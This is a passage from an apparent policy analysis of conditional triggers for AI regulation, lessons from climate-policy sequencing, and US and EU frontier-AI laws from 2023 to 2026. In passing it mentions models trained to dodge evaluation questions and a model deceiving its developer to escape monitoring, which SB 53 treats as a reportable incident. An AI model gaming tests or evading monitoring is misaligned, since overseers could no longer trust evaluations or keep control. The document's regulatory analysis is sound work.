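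Suppose the assessors put one company's risk at 2 percent, almost all of it from the model the company is already running. Stopping the next training run wouldn't reduce that risk. The company would have to restrict the current model or halve the risk through research. On Gan's figures, halving it takes about three months with all the company's computing power, or almost six if safety research is half as productive.

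The limit is also less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed at 1 percent a month would have about an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If five companies did so and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that year would be about 45 percent.

Measuring the risk is the weakest part. Nobody knows how to tell a risk of 1 percent a month from a risk of 0.1 percent, and two honest assessors could easily differ by more than that. A practical rule would need a substitute, such as a test score, a number of serious incidents or an amount of computation. These are easier to measure but less closely connected to the danger.

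Kolt and colleagues see advantages in leaving triggers unspecified. They point out that the EU's AI Act doesn't say what evidence would lead to a change in its list of high-risk uses, and they argue that detailed rules can't anticipate everything. A flexible standard would let regulators respond to a danger nobody foresaw. But someone would have to decide that the evidence was sufficient, probably while companies and politicians argued that it wasn't, and conditional rules are written largely to avoid that argument.

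### Missed, gamed or rewritten

A trigger can fail to activate a rule because it measures the wrong thing, as the states' compute threshold did for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A capability test can also fail if the assessors can pay for only a little computation, because they may record a model as safe when a user with a larger budget could make it dangerous.

Companies can also game a trigger. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI company could cheat less blatantly by training a model to refuse the particular questions in a test, hiring a lenient assessor, or stopping just below the threshold and improving the model by other means. Surprise tests and assessors the company doesn't choose would help.

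Even an accurate trigger may not last long enough to take effect, because the legislators who set it can also change it. In 1985 Congress set falling targets for the federal deficit, with automatic spending cuts if it missed them. As the targets became painful, Congress postponed them in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990.

Most existing conditional rules for dangerous abilities in frontier models are company policies, in which a company promises extra safeguards once its models reach a stated level. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies if the company observes or expects this acceleration. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

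Including expectations makes the threshold harder to miss, because the company doesn't have to wait until the acceleration is obvious, but it also gives the company a lot of discretion over the date. METR had published its own estimate of the acceleration five days earlier, and thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated it. Outside scrutiny may have influenced the decision, though the order of events doesn't prove that.

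Anthropic has also rewritten the policy. The 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment in its original form, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its own framework in 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

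The argument is reasonable, but acting on it makes the promises weakest when competition is most intense, which is when they matter most. A law that bound every developer in a country would remove part of the problem, though foreign rivals would remain. Han's simulations suggest a lighter approach, in which companies choose whether to make a safety commitment and face penalties only for breaking one. California's SB 53 goes further by making safety frameworks compulsory, but a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

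Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. A fixed trigger lacks this advantage, because new evidence can make it look mistaken and give its opponents a good excuse to remove it. To help a trigger last, a government could schedule regular revisions and delay any loosening by a year, so that nobody could abolish the trigger just before it applied.

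A rule can also specify what happens when nobody completes the measurement. If the obligation begins automatically once an assessment is overdue, a company gains nothing by delaying the assessor's access. But a slow or understaffed assessor could then halt a safe product.

The two-period example gives a rough idea of how reliable a conditional rule has to be. Suppose passing one costs 1 and the government has no other way to act in the second period. The conditional rule then beats a strict rule now, with certain repeal, if it works more than half the time when the technology is dangerous. If a safe technology would also trigger it a quarter of the time, false alarms add 2 to the expected cost, and the rule has to work at least 61 percent of the time.

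## How an early policy can make a stricter one possible

Legislators have to agree today on what should happen later to pass a conditional rule, and often they can't. A mild law may be the most they can pass. Its value depends partly on whether it makes a stricter one easier or harder to pass. Most of the evidence comes from climate policy, where many governments began with subsidies and voluntary schemes and turned to stricter measures years later.

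### Path dependence

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses "path dependence" to describe processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. People often use the term more broadly, to mean only that history matters.

Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, and the early draws largely decide it. The expected final share of red is two thirds if the first ball drawn is red and one third if it is black. The colour of the hundredth ball drawn changes the expected share by only about one percentage point.

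The economist Brian Arthur identified four reasons why a technology can become harder to replace once it is in use, and Pierson applies them to politics. All four can apply to a law that makes companies report accidents. The first is set-up costs. Once the agency has built a secure database, a second law that uses it costs less than the first did. The second is learning, as staff find out which reports matter. The third is coordination, as neighbouring states copy the reporting form because companies already know how to fill it in. The fourth is expectations, as companies that believe reporting is here to stay stop fighting it and plan around it. These effects make the reporting law easier to keep and extend. They also make a different approach, such as leaving accidents to the courts, less attractive than it was at the start, even if it would have worked better.

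Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence. A company with a bad product loses customers, but citizens can't switch to a different ministry. It is also hard to tell which policy caused which result, and people in power can change the rules in their own favour.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a bad path counts as a mistake only if someone could have chosen a better one at the time. Pierson replies that scholars still need to explain how societies ended up where they are, but he accepts that path dependence is of little use to policymakers who can't recognise it in advance. The same limit applies to anyone planning a series of AI laws.

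### Policy feedback

Policy feedback is the effect of a policy on the interests, opinions and institutions that shape later policy. The standard American example is Social Security. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that the pension gave older people money, free time and a reason to vote. They became one of the country's most politically active groups and defended the programme whenever politicians threatened it.

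Public opinion can change even among people who don't gain financially from a policy, if they notice that it works. Institutions change when officials learn to do something they couldn't do before.

The legal scholar Eric Biber recommends using the first of these effects deliberately. In Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, he argues that climate policy should begin with subsidies for particular industries, because companies that have invested in clean energy will lobby to protect their investment. Their growth makes the technology cheaper, so the next law costs less and has more supporters. The political scientist Nina Kelsey calls this loop a "green spiral". It can't continue forever, because subsidies cost more as they succeed. Subsidies can also be unfair. Taxpayers in general paid for the discount on electric cars, whose first buyers were mostly well off.

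### Four barriers to a strict policy

Most economists would rather start with a carbon price, meaning a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, which a government can impose through a tax or by making polluters hold permits. In 2016, carbon prices covered about 13 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and most were low. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, asked what was stopping governments. Their model is still the most developed account of policy sequencing, and they published a journal version in 2018 as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*. It has four barriers:

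- Cost. The clean technology is expensive, or the policy is a wasteful way to promote it.
- Distribution. The losers are few and well organised, while the people who benefit are scattered and may not be born yet.
- Institutions. Agencies lack expertise, or too many people can veto the policy.
- Free riding. Other countries benefit without paying, and factories may move to them.

Each barrier puts a cap on how strict a policy can be, and the lowest cap decides the outcome. If C, D, I and F are the caps set by cost, distribution, institutions and free riding, the strictest feasible policy is

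S = min(C, D, I, F)

Suppose we measure strictness from 0 to 100 and a government starts with the caps in the first row below.

| First step | Cost | Distribution | Institutions | Free riding | Strictest feasible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 45 | 70 | 30 |
| Train the agency | 60 | 30 | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Subsidise a clean industry | 60 | 65 | 45 | 70 | 45 |
| Do both | 60 | 65 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

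Training the agency alone does not allow a stricter policy, because opposition from those the policy would hurt still limits its strictness to 30. A subsidy that creates new supporters raises the limit to 45, at which point the agency's lack of training prevents a stricter policy. If the government does both, cost becomes the tightest limit, and further training would not raise it.

A policy that loosens one barrier can also tighten another. If the subsidy raised energy bills so much that the cost cap fell from 60 to 40, the government could go only to 40 rather than 45. Pahle and colleagues would count a step as successful if it loosens at least one barrier without making the others worse, though they admit this is hard to judge.

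Early training helps more in the model than the table suggests. If training takes five years and building an industry takes two, a government that starts both at once will be ready in five years, while one that trains its agency after building the industry will need seven. This is roughly Winter and Bullock's case for building institutional capacity now. Their argument holds only if something else loosens the tighter barrier in the meantime.

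Pahle and colleagues say that to identify a successful sequence, a researcher has to show that a barrier existed, explain exactly how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. Without this evidence, it's easy to mistake any series of increasingly strict laws for a successful sequence.

### Germany

In 2000, solar power in Germany needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour, many times what the electricity was worth. A law passed that year guaranteed renewable producers a long-term fixed price and a connection to the grid, and electricity customers paid for it through a surcharge on their bills. Lawmakers openly intended to create a protected market in which manufacturers could learn to make the equipment cheaply.

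The law lowered several barriers. Costs fell sharply. The money went to new manufacturers and investors, who counterbalanced the big utilities that had resisted renewables. The environment ministry, founded after Chernobyl to deal with nuclear safety, had learned energy policy by running a smaller version of the scheme from 1991. In 2002 its minister also took over renewables from the economics ministry, which had favoured the established energy companies. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewables' share of electricity from 20 percent to 30 percent, and in 2011 it adopted a target of at least 80 percent by 2050.

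The policy's success then made cost a barrier again. The surcharge rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013, and public criticism pushed the government to replace fixed prices with a cheaper system that later used auctions. By 2016, more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, were exempt from at least part of the surcharge. The exemptions probably saved the policy, but they raised costs for everyone who still paid the full surcharge.

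Germany easily meets the first of the three requirements, because the high cost of solar power in 2000 is well documented. The second is harder to meet, because Pahle and colleagues note that global markets now drive most of the fall in costs, so the German law deserves only part of the credit. The Fukushima nuclear accident complicates the third, because it happened a few months before parliament passed the 2011 package. But the government had already announced the 80 percent goal in September 2010, so Fukushima can't be the whole explanation.

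### California

California's main advantage was an experienced agency. By the time the Air Resources Board took on climate change, it had regulated air pollution for decades and had expert staff and a working relationship with the legislature. The state regulated emissions from new cars in 2002, covered the wider economy with a 2006 law, and added a market in emission permits. Its target for renewable electricity rose from 20 percent to 33 and then to 50.

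The new interests defended the climate rules in 2010, when opponents put forward a ballot initiative that would have effectively repealed them. Green businesses campaigned against the initiative, as did some utilities, which by then owned renewable plants or had long contracts with them, and it failed. Pahle and colleagues suspect that spending a quarter of the permit revenue on disadvantaged communities has helped the programme last, since environmental justice groups had been among the main opponents of the permit market.

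California also found a way around free riding. Federal law lets it request permission to set stricter car standards than the rest of the country, and other states may then copy them. The federal government repeatedly tightened its own standards afterward.

### The same order in other countries

Germany and California are two of the world's climate leaders, so they may be unusual. In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) looked for the same order in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. In their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, they sorted climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and carbon prices, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six sectors.

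Fifteen of the countries had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. In 12 of them, the carbon price tended to come after all seven other types of policy. If the order were random, we would expect that in about two countries. But five of the 15 got their carbon price from a single European decision in 2003, so there are only about 11 independent cases.

The researchers also counted how many of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector each country had used. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had used about 11 more of them than countries that hadn't adopted one. Those with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result depends more on which countries are in the sample.

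Linsenmeier and colleagues don't claim that the earlier policies caused the later ones. A government that already plans a carbon price might prepare for it by passing other policies first, and some countries are keener on all kinds of climate policy. The gap between adopters and the rest shrank when the researchers accounted for differences such as wealth and fossil fuel reserves. They had to leave out pioneers such as Finland, Sweden and Norway because the data were incomplete. Finland introduced its carbon tax in 1990, when it can't have had many other climate policies, so the pattern might look weaker with those countries included.

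### Whether voters come round

A new industry may support a tax that the public still rejects. In *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters in June 2021, around the time of a national vote on a stricter climate law. Each voter rated four pairs of invented policy packages that randomly varied in their emission target, their taxes on petrol, heating oil, meat and flights, and their use of the revenue. The voters also said whether existing policies that reward climate-friendly behaviour had influenced their own behaviour.

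Among people who reported no influence, average support on a five-point scale fell from 3.04 for packages without a petrol tax to 2.66 for packages with the highest one, 0.56 francs a litre. Among people who reported some influence, it fell only slightly, from 3.16 to 3.09. Support also fell less steeply in places with many charging stations for electric cars than in places with none, but it was lower there when packages had no petrol tax. At the highest tax, support was almost the same in both, at 2.89 with many stations and 2.86 with none.

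Montfort and colleagues randomized the policy packages but not who benefited from a subsidy, so people who already liked climate policy may have been readier to say that it had influenced them. They respond that this bias should appear mostly among left-wing voters, whereas they found the strongest link among right-wing voters. This weakens the objection, but right-wing voters who credit a climate subsidy with changing their behaviour are probably unusual in other ways too.

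In the actual vote, on 13 June, 51.6 percent rejected the law. Its most disputed part was a carbon price on motor fuel. Switzerland had subsidised renewable electricity since 2009, but twelve years of benefits had not been enough to win a majority for the law. The government went back to subsidies, and in June 2023, 59.1 percent of voters approved a law based on them. This may have been another step in the sequence, or Swiss voters may simply prefer subsidies to taxes.

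### What it costs to start with subsidies

Starting with subsidies also delays the policy that economists think is eventually needed. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of that delay in the United States. Its energy model covers all fifty states up to 2050, according to Clark's *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*. Every path in the model reaches the same total emissions, so a slow start means a higher carbon price later. Peng's *What About Emissions?* reports the main figures.

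| Path | Emissions cut by 2030, compared with 2015 | Carbon price needed in 2050, compared with starting with one |
|---|---|---|
| Steady subsidies, carbon price within 10 years | 32% | 11% higher |
| Steady subsidies, carbon price after 20 years | 32% | Up to 40% higher |
| Subsidies that stop and start, late carbon price | 24% | 67% higher |

Subsidies worked well at first, but they didn't make the later carbon price unnecessary or even much smaller. They made clean energy cheaper without making fossil fuels more expensive, so the oil and gas industries stayed large. This is a problem for the green spiral, because a government that tried to introduce a carbon price would still face its opponents.

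The model can show that a ten-year delay is fairly cheap. It doesn't include voters or lobbyists, so it can't show whether the delay would increase support for the carbon price.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 has since been a hard test of the political half of the argument in the United States. It offered large tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make them, and it passed without any Republican votes. Many supporters expected the money to protect the law, because Republicans would not want to close factories in their own districts. Most of the announced factory investment did go to districts that Republicans represented.

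In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut the credits anyway, in the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending law. Wang (2025), in *The Next Stage of Climate and Industrial Policy Demands Carbon Pricing*, calls the change a decisive scaling back. The credit for new electric cars ended that September. To qualify for credits, new wind and solar projects had to begin construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027.

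In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter supporting the credits. The final bill passed the House by 218 votes to 214, so two of them could have stopped it by changing sides, but almost all of them voted for it. The bill also contained the tax cuts their party wanted most, and the president was pressing them to pass it. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage survived for much longer than those for wind and solar, so lobbying probably had some effect.

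Peng reads this as an incomplete sequence, because the subsidies didn't last long enough and no carbon price was on the way. Under three years is short compared with Germany, and many of the factories hadn't opened. Driscoll's *Laying Green Groundwork* (2025), published five months after the cuts, still argues that sequencing can work in the United States. But supporters of the theory could call any failed sequence incomplete, so they should say how many years of benefits a policy needs before they would expect it to survive a hostile Congress. The episode is fairly strong evidence against the idea that benefits alone create reliable defenders within a few years.

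### Who would gain from stricter AI rules?

| Barrier | What loosened it in climate policy | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Subsidies that made solar and wind power cheaper | Public money for safety research and cheaper tests |
| Distribution | New companies with income to defend | Evaluators, security firms, insurers |
| Institutions | Agencies that practised on smaller programmes | Offices that begin with incident reports |
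| Free riding | Linked carbon markets, copied standards | Shared tests, copied laws, ways to verify compliance |

The institutional row applies most easily to AI. An office that has handled two years of incident reports is in a similar position to California's air regulator in 2002.

The distribution row is much more doubtful. Solar companies competed with coal, so a rule that hurt coal helped them. Frontier AI has no obvious rival industry. Evaluators would earn more if a law required outside testing, but the developers are their customers. Security firms would gain from a duty to protect model weights, but they also gain when AI makes cyberattacks more common. Insurers might demand strict standards if they had to pay for AI accidents, much as American fire insurers funded the testing of electrical equipment in the 1890s. But they can also refuse to cover the risk. In 2025, some American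 insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from their policies.

These businesses could all profit from more checking of AI, but not from less AI. They might therefore help to move policy from disclosure rules to audits, and perhaps from audits to licences, but then oppose a cap on training because it would shrink their market. Pahle and colleagues report anecdotal evidence of something similar in Germany, where renewable energy companies have resisted a stricter carbon price that would replace their subsidies.

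Even an industry that profits from a rule may lack the power to keep it intact. After the Enron scandal, Congress in 2002 required auditors to check the internal financial controls of listed companies. Auditors earned a good deal from this work and opposed exempting smaller companies, but Congress permanently exempted those companies in 2010. The rule still applies to larger ones.

Developers might become supporters, as California's utilities did. A company that has already paid for safety staff has a reason to want its rivals to pay for them too, but it has less reason to want a stricter rule for itself unless it thinks it could comply more cheaply than they could.

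Many governments' first AI policies strengthen the companies that later laws would restrain. Governments offer developers public contracts, help with electricity supply and quick permits for data centres. These policies also create feedback, because they give investors, construction workers and local officials income to defend. Pierson's point about power applies too, since a company that gains political influence can use it to shape the next set of rules. To copy the climate sequence, a government would probably have to fund something the developers don't control, such as independent testing laboratories or research on verification.

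The cost barrier may also rise over time. Giving up coal became easier as solar power improved, but frontier models have no similar substitute, and the more useful they become, the more a country loses by restricting them. This is a serious problem for a cap on training. It matters less for rules that let development continue with better safeguards, because research can make the safeguards cheaper.

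### Whether there is time

In the countries that Linsenmeier and colleagues studied, carbon prices followed other climate policies by an average of about 5 years in the European Union to 18 in Canada. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held for five years, the length of task that AI models can complete would double about 17 times. The trend may well end sooner, but a sequence of AI policies that moved at the pace of climate policy could easily finish after the decisions that matter.

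Some kinds of feedback are much faster than others. Companies start preparing for a law as soon as they believe it will pass, and an agency's staff can learn a lot in a year. A new industry or a change in public attitudes takes longer to develop. A fast sequence would therefore have to rely mostly on institutions and expectations, so its success would depend more on the agency's competence.

Governments can also save time by copying each other. After accounting for differences between countries, Linsenmeier and colleagues found that recent adopters of a carbon price had fewer other policies in place than earlier adopters did. Cheaper technology explains some of this, but later adopters could also see how carbon prices had worked elsewhere. AI regulators can similarly share tests and legal definitions, which might let a second country skip steps the first one needed.

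### When a weak law blocks a strong one

Feedback can also stop a sequence after its first step. Voters may feel the problem has been dealt with, as the thermostat model predicts. Politicians who have just passed one bill may not want to spend another year on the subject. Companies that have paid to comply with the first law will resist a different one. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) warn in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* that starting with benefits risks "excess rent capture and lock-in", meaning that companies keep collecting the subsidies and policy stays at that stage.

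Experiments suggest that a weak policy can reduce public support for a stricter one. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that fewer people supported a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge, such as signing households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The effect shrank when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that voluntary action by companies can reduce demand for a law, which is a reason to worry about voluntary AI commitments. But both studies measured survey responses, and a legislature might behave differently years later.

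American law has examples of both outcomes. The drug law of 1906 was weak, and Congress strengthened it only after disasters, in 1938 after a medicine killed more than a hundred people and in 1962 after thalidomide. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had a worse record. It let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new safety tests, and it made restrictions so hard to justify that in 1991 a court threw out most of a ban on asbestos. Congress didn't overhaul the law until 2016.

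The climate data don't show which outcome is more common. Linsenmeier and colleagues worked out the order of policies only for countries that eventually adopted a carbon price. By the end of 2020, the countries without one had used 24 of the 48 combinations on average, while the adopters had used about 30 when they introduced theirs. Some of the countries without a carbon price may still adopt one, and others may never do so.

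A rough calculation shows how much blocking would make a weak law a mistake. Suppose a strong law is worth 100 and has a 30 percent chance of passing later if there is no weak law now, for an expected value of 30. A weak law is worth 20 by itself. If it leaves a probability p of getting the strong one, its expected value is

20(1 − p) + 100p = 20 + 80p

Suppose a strong law is worth 100 and has a 30 percent chance of passing if no weak law comes first, so waiting for it has an expected value of 30. Suppose also that a weak law alone is worth 20, and that p is the chance a strong law replaces it later. Passing the weak law first then has an expected value of 100p + 20(1 − p). This exceeds 30 as long as p is above 12.5 percent, so the weak law is worth passing even if it halves the chance of a strong one. If the weak law is worth only 2, because it does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe,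 p has to stay above about 28.6 percent. In that case, the weak law is worse than waiting if it lowers the chance of a strong one by even two percentage points. People who disagree about mild AI rules may agree about the politics and differ mainly on how much protection those rules give.

Lawmakers can draft the first law so that it is easier to tighten later. Exemptions often make tightening harder, because the companies that receive them fight to keep them. Pahle and colleagues point to rules that apply strict standards to new plants and spare old ones, which governments find hard to reverse. European governments had more success with emission permits, which they gave to power companies for free at first and later made them buy at auction. An expiry date on each exemption would help, since its defenders would then need a new vote to keep it.

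Leaving other governments free to go further also helps. The chemical industry accepted reform in 2016 partly because states had been passing their own chemical laws, and companies preferred a single federal standard to dozens of different ones. Pahle and colleagues describe the same pressure in climate policy, where differing state rules can push a national government to act. A weak federal law that overrides state laws removes that pressure, so it is much more likely to be the last law for a long time.

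## The order of rules for frontier AI since 2023

Between 2023 and 2026, American rules for frontier AI went from voluntary promises to published safety plans and then, in one state, to compulsory audits. This order resembles the policy sequences that climate researchers describe, though Pahle and colleagues also ask whether each earlier measure removed an obstacle to the next. Most of the steps since 2023 did so only partly.

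### From promises to SB 1047

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and test new models before release, partly with outside experts. Eight more companies joined in September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable.

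California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months later. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The duties on testing and cybersecurity fit that description, but other parts of the bill went well beyond those commitments. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to be able to shut a model down completely before starting to train it. The developer could not release a model, or use it internally for ordinary work, if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing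 power to train a covered model.

The bill had already become milder by then. Under the original, described in Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, developers would have had to decide whether a model qualified for a "positive safety determination", meaning that they reasonably believed it had no hazardous capability and wasn't close to having one. The final version would have required reasonable care. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley still opposed it, as Gluck reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said that efforts to regulate AI safety were critical but that this bill would have stifled innovation.

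### The veto and the expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

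Newsom asked three experts to advise the state, and their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. Much of it is about timing, with internet security as an example. Academics were warning about computer security by the 1970s, while the internet was still a government project. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, its security flaws were effectively locked in. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to govern AI may not last either, though they don't claim to know whether the most extreme warnings are right.

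The internet is an awkward example, because Winter and Bullock cite the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet as a success. Light regulation probably helped the internet grow, but insecure early designs have since done its users a lot of harm. The case therefore supports early attention to security more than early regulation in general.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended published safety information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. They wanted incident reporting to start with a narrow definition of harm, which officials would revise as they learned from the reports. Some commenters on the draft objected to its comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies had volunteered much more about their products' risks.

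### What survived into SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The law adopted key elements of the expert report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) has the full text, which readers can compare with the vetoed bill.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
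| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies covered | Any size | Most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company sets its own plan and must follow it |
| Shutdown ability | Required before training | Dropped |
| Unreasonably risky models | No release or ordinary internal use | No ban, but a risk summary on release |
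| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees responsible for managing safety risks |
| Computing clusters | Operators check customers | Dropped |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None, reports go to the emergency services office |
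| Largest fine | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 kept most of the SB 1047 provisions that produced information but dropped most of those that could have stopped a model. The duty of care survives only in the findings, where the legislature says that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The fines are also smaller. On a $100 million training run, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first violation that caused or threatened serious harm, ten times SB 53's maximum.

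SB 53 did add a few requirements, such as regular summaries of risks from internal use. It also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count as a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt.

Newsom was the most important person to change sides. His stated reasons for the veto don't fully explain the change, because SB 53 also singles out large models, keeps the same compute threshold, and applies regardless of where people use a model. A size threshold may have seemed more tolerable to him with lighter duties attached. His own experts had also recommended much of the content by then, so he could sign without appearing to reverse himself.

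Anthropic cautiously approved of SB 1047's final version and later endorsed SB 53. OpenAI was slower to support state legislation. In 2025 it asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of separate state rules, and it did not support new California bills on auditing until 2026.

The same campaigners supported both SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were among the groups that promised more work on legislation in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). An analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature lists both groups, the first now called Encode, among the bill's three sponsors. The failed bill therefore left behind an organised coalition as well as the organised opposition that Leicht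 describes.

Of the steps before SB 53, SB 1047 has the best evidence of influencing it, though it never became law. Its veto led to an expert report, whose language the legislature cites twice in SB 53's findings. The voluntary commitments probably helped too, since a company that already published a safety framework had little reason to fight a law requiring one.

### How the $100 million test aged

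SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The two thresholds coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. If that price halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the law. A developer could then use twice as much computation before the law applied, without any amendment to it.

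A state agency could have revised the compute threshold every year, but the dollar threshold could change only with inflation. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^24 operations in response to DeepSeek, the company's model would have been exempt because its reported training cost was far below the $100 million minimum.

New York's legislators put the same $100 million test in the RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025, about five months after DeepSeek's models became famous. The bill also covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The amended law dropped both provisions.

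California's replacement, SB 53, also has problems. It uses a test based on training computation, then one based on revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against using computation alone, except perhaps as a simple first filter, and had warned that tests based on company size could miss small developers with powerful models. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

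### New York steps down

The original RAISE Act was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. According to Cooley, it required annual audits, banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

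New York's amendments of March 2026 removed the audits, the release ban and the special protection for whistleblowers, and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Much of the new wording came almost directly from California's law. New York had voted for a stricter policy, but the coordination effect that Pierson describes led it to weaken the law to match California's existing rules.

New York, unlike California, gained a new office that can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements, so a stricter reporting rule might not need another vote in the legislature. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, and developers pay a fee towards its costs.

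### Audits return in 2026

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate large frontier developers and the first to require annual independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Apart from the audits, legislators modelled the law largely on California's and New York's, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. MeriTalk reported that the bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

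*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that an Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own published framework. A company with a weak framework could pass every year by following it. But an auditor can expose a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it, and such a company is harder to expose under a disclosure law alone.

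California then set rules for AI auditors. On 9 September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

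Illinois and California are introducing audits and an auditing profession in opposite orders. Illinois requires audits without a long-established profession to carry them out, while California is organising the profession before SB 53 requires any audits. California's approach may produce better auditors, although Illinois will get results sooner.

### The European timetable

The European Union put several steps into one law, the AI Act. It entered into force in August 2024, and its main parts apply on different dates.

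| Part of the Act | Original date | Latest date under the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

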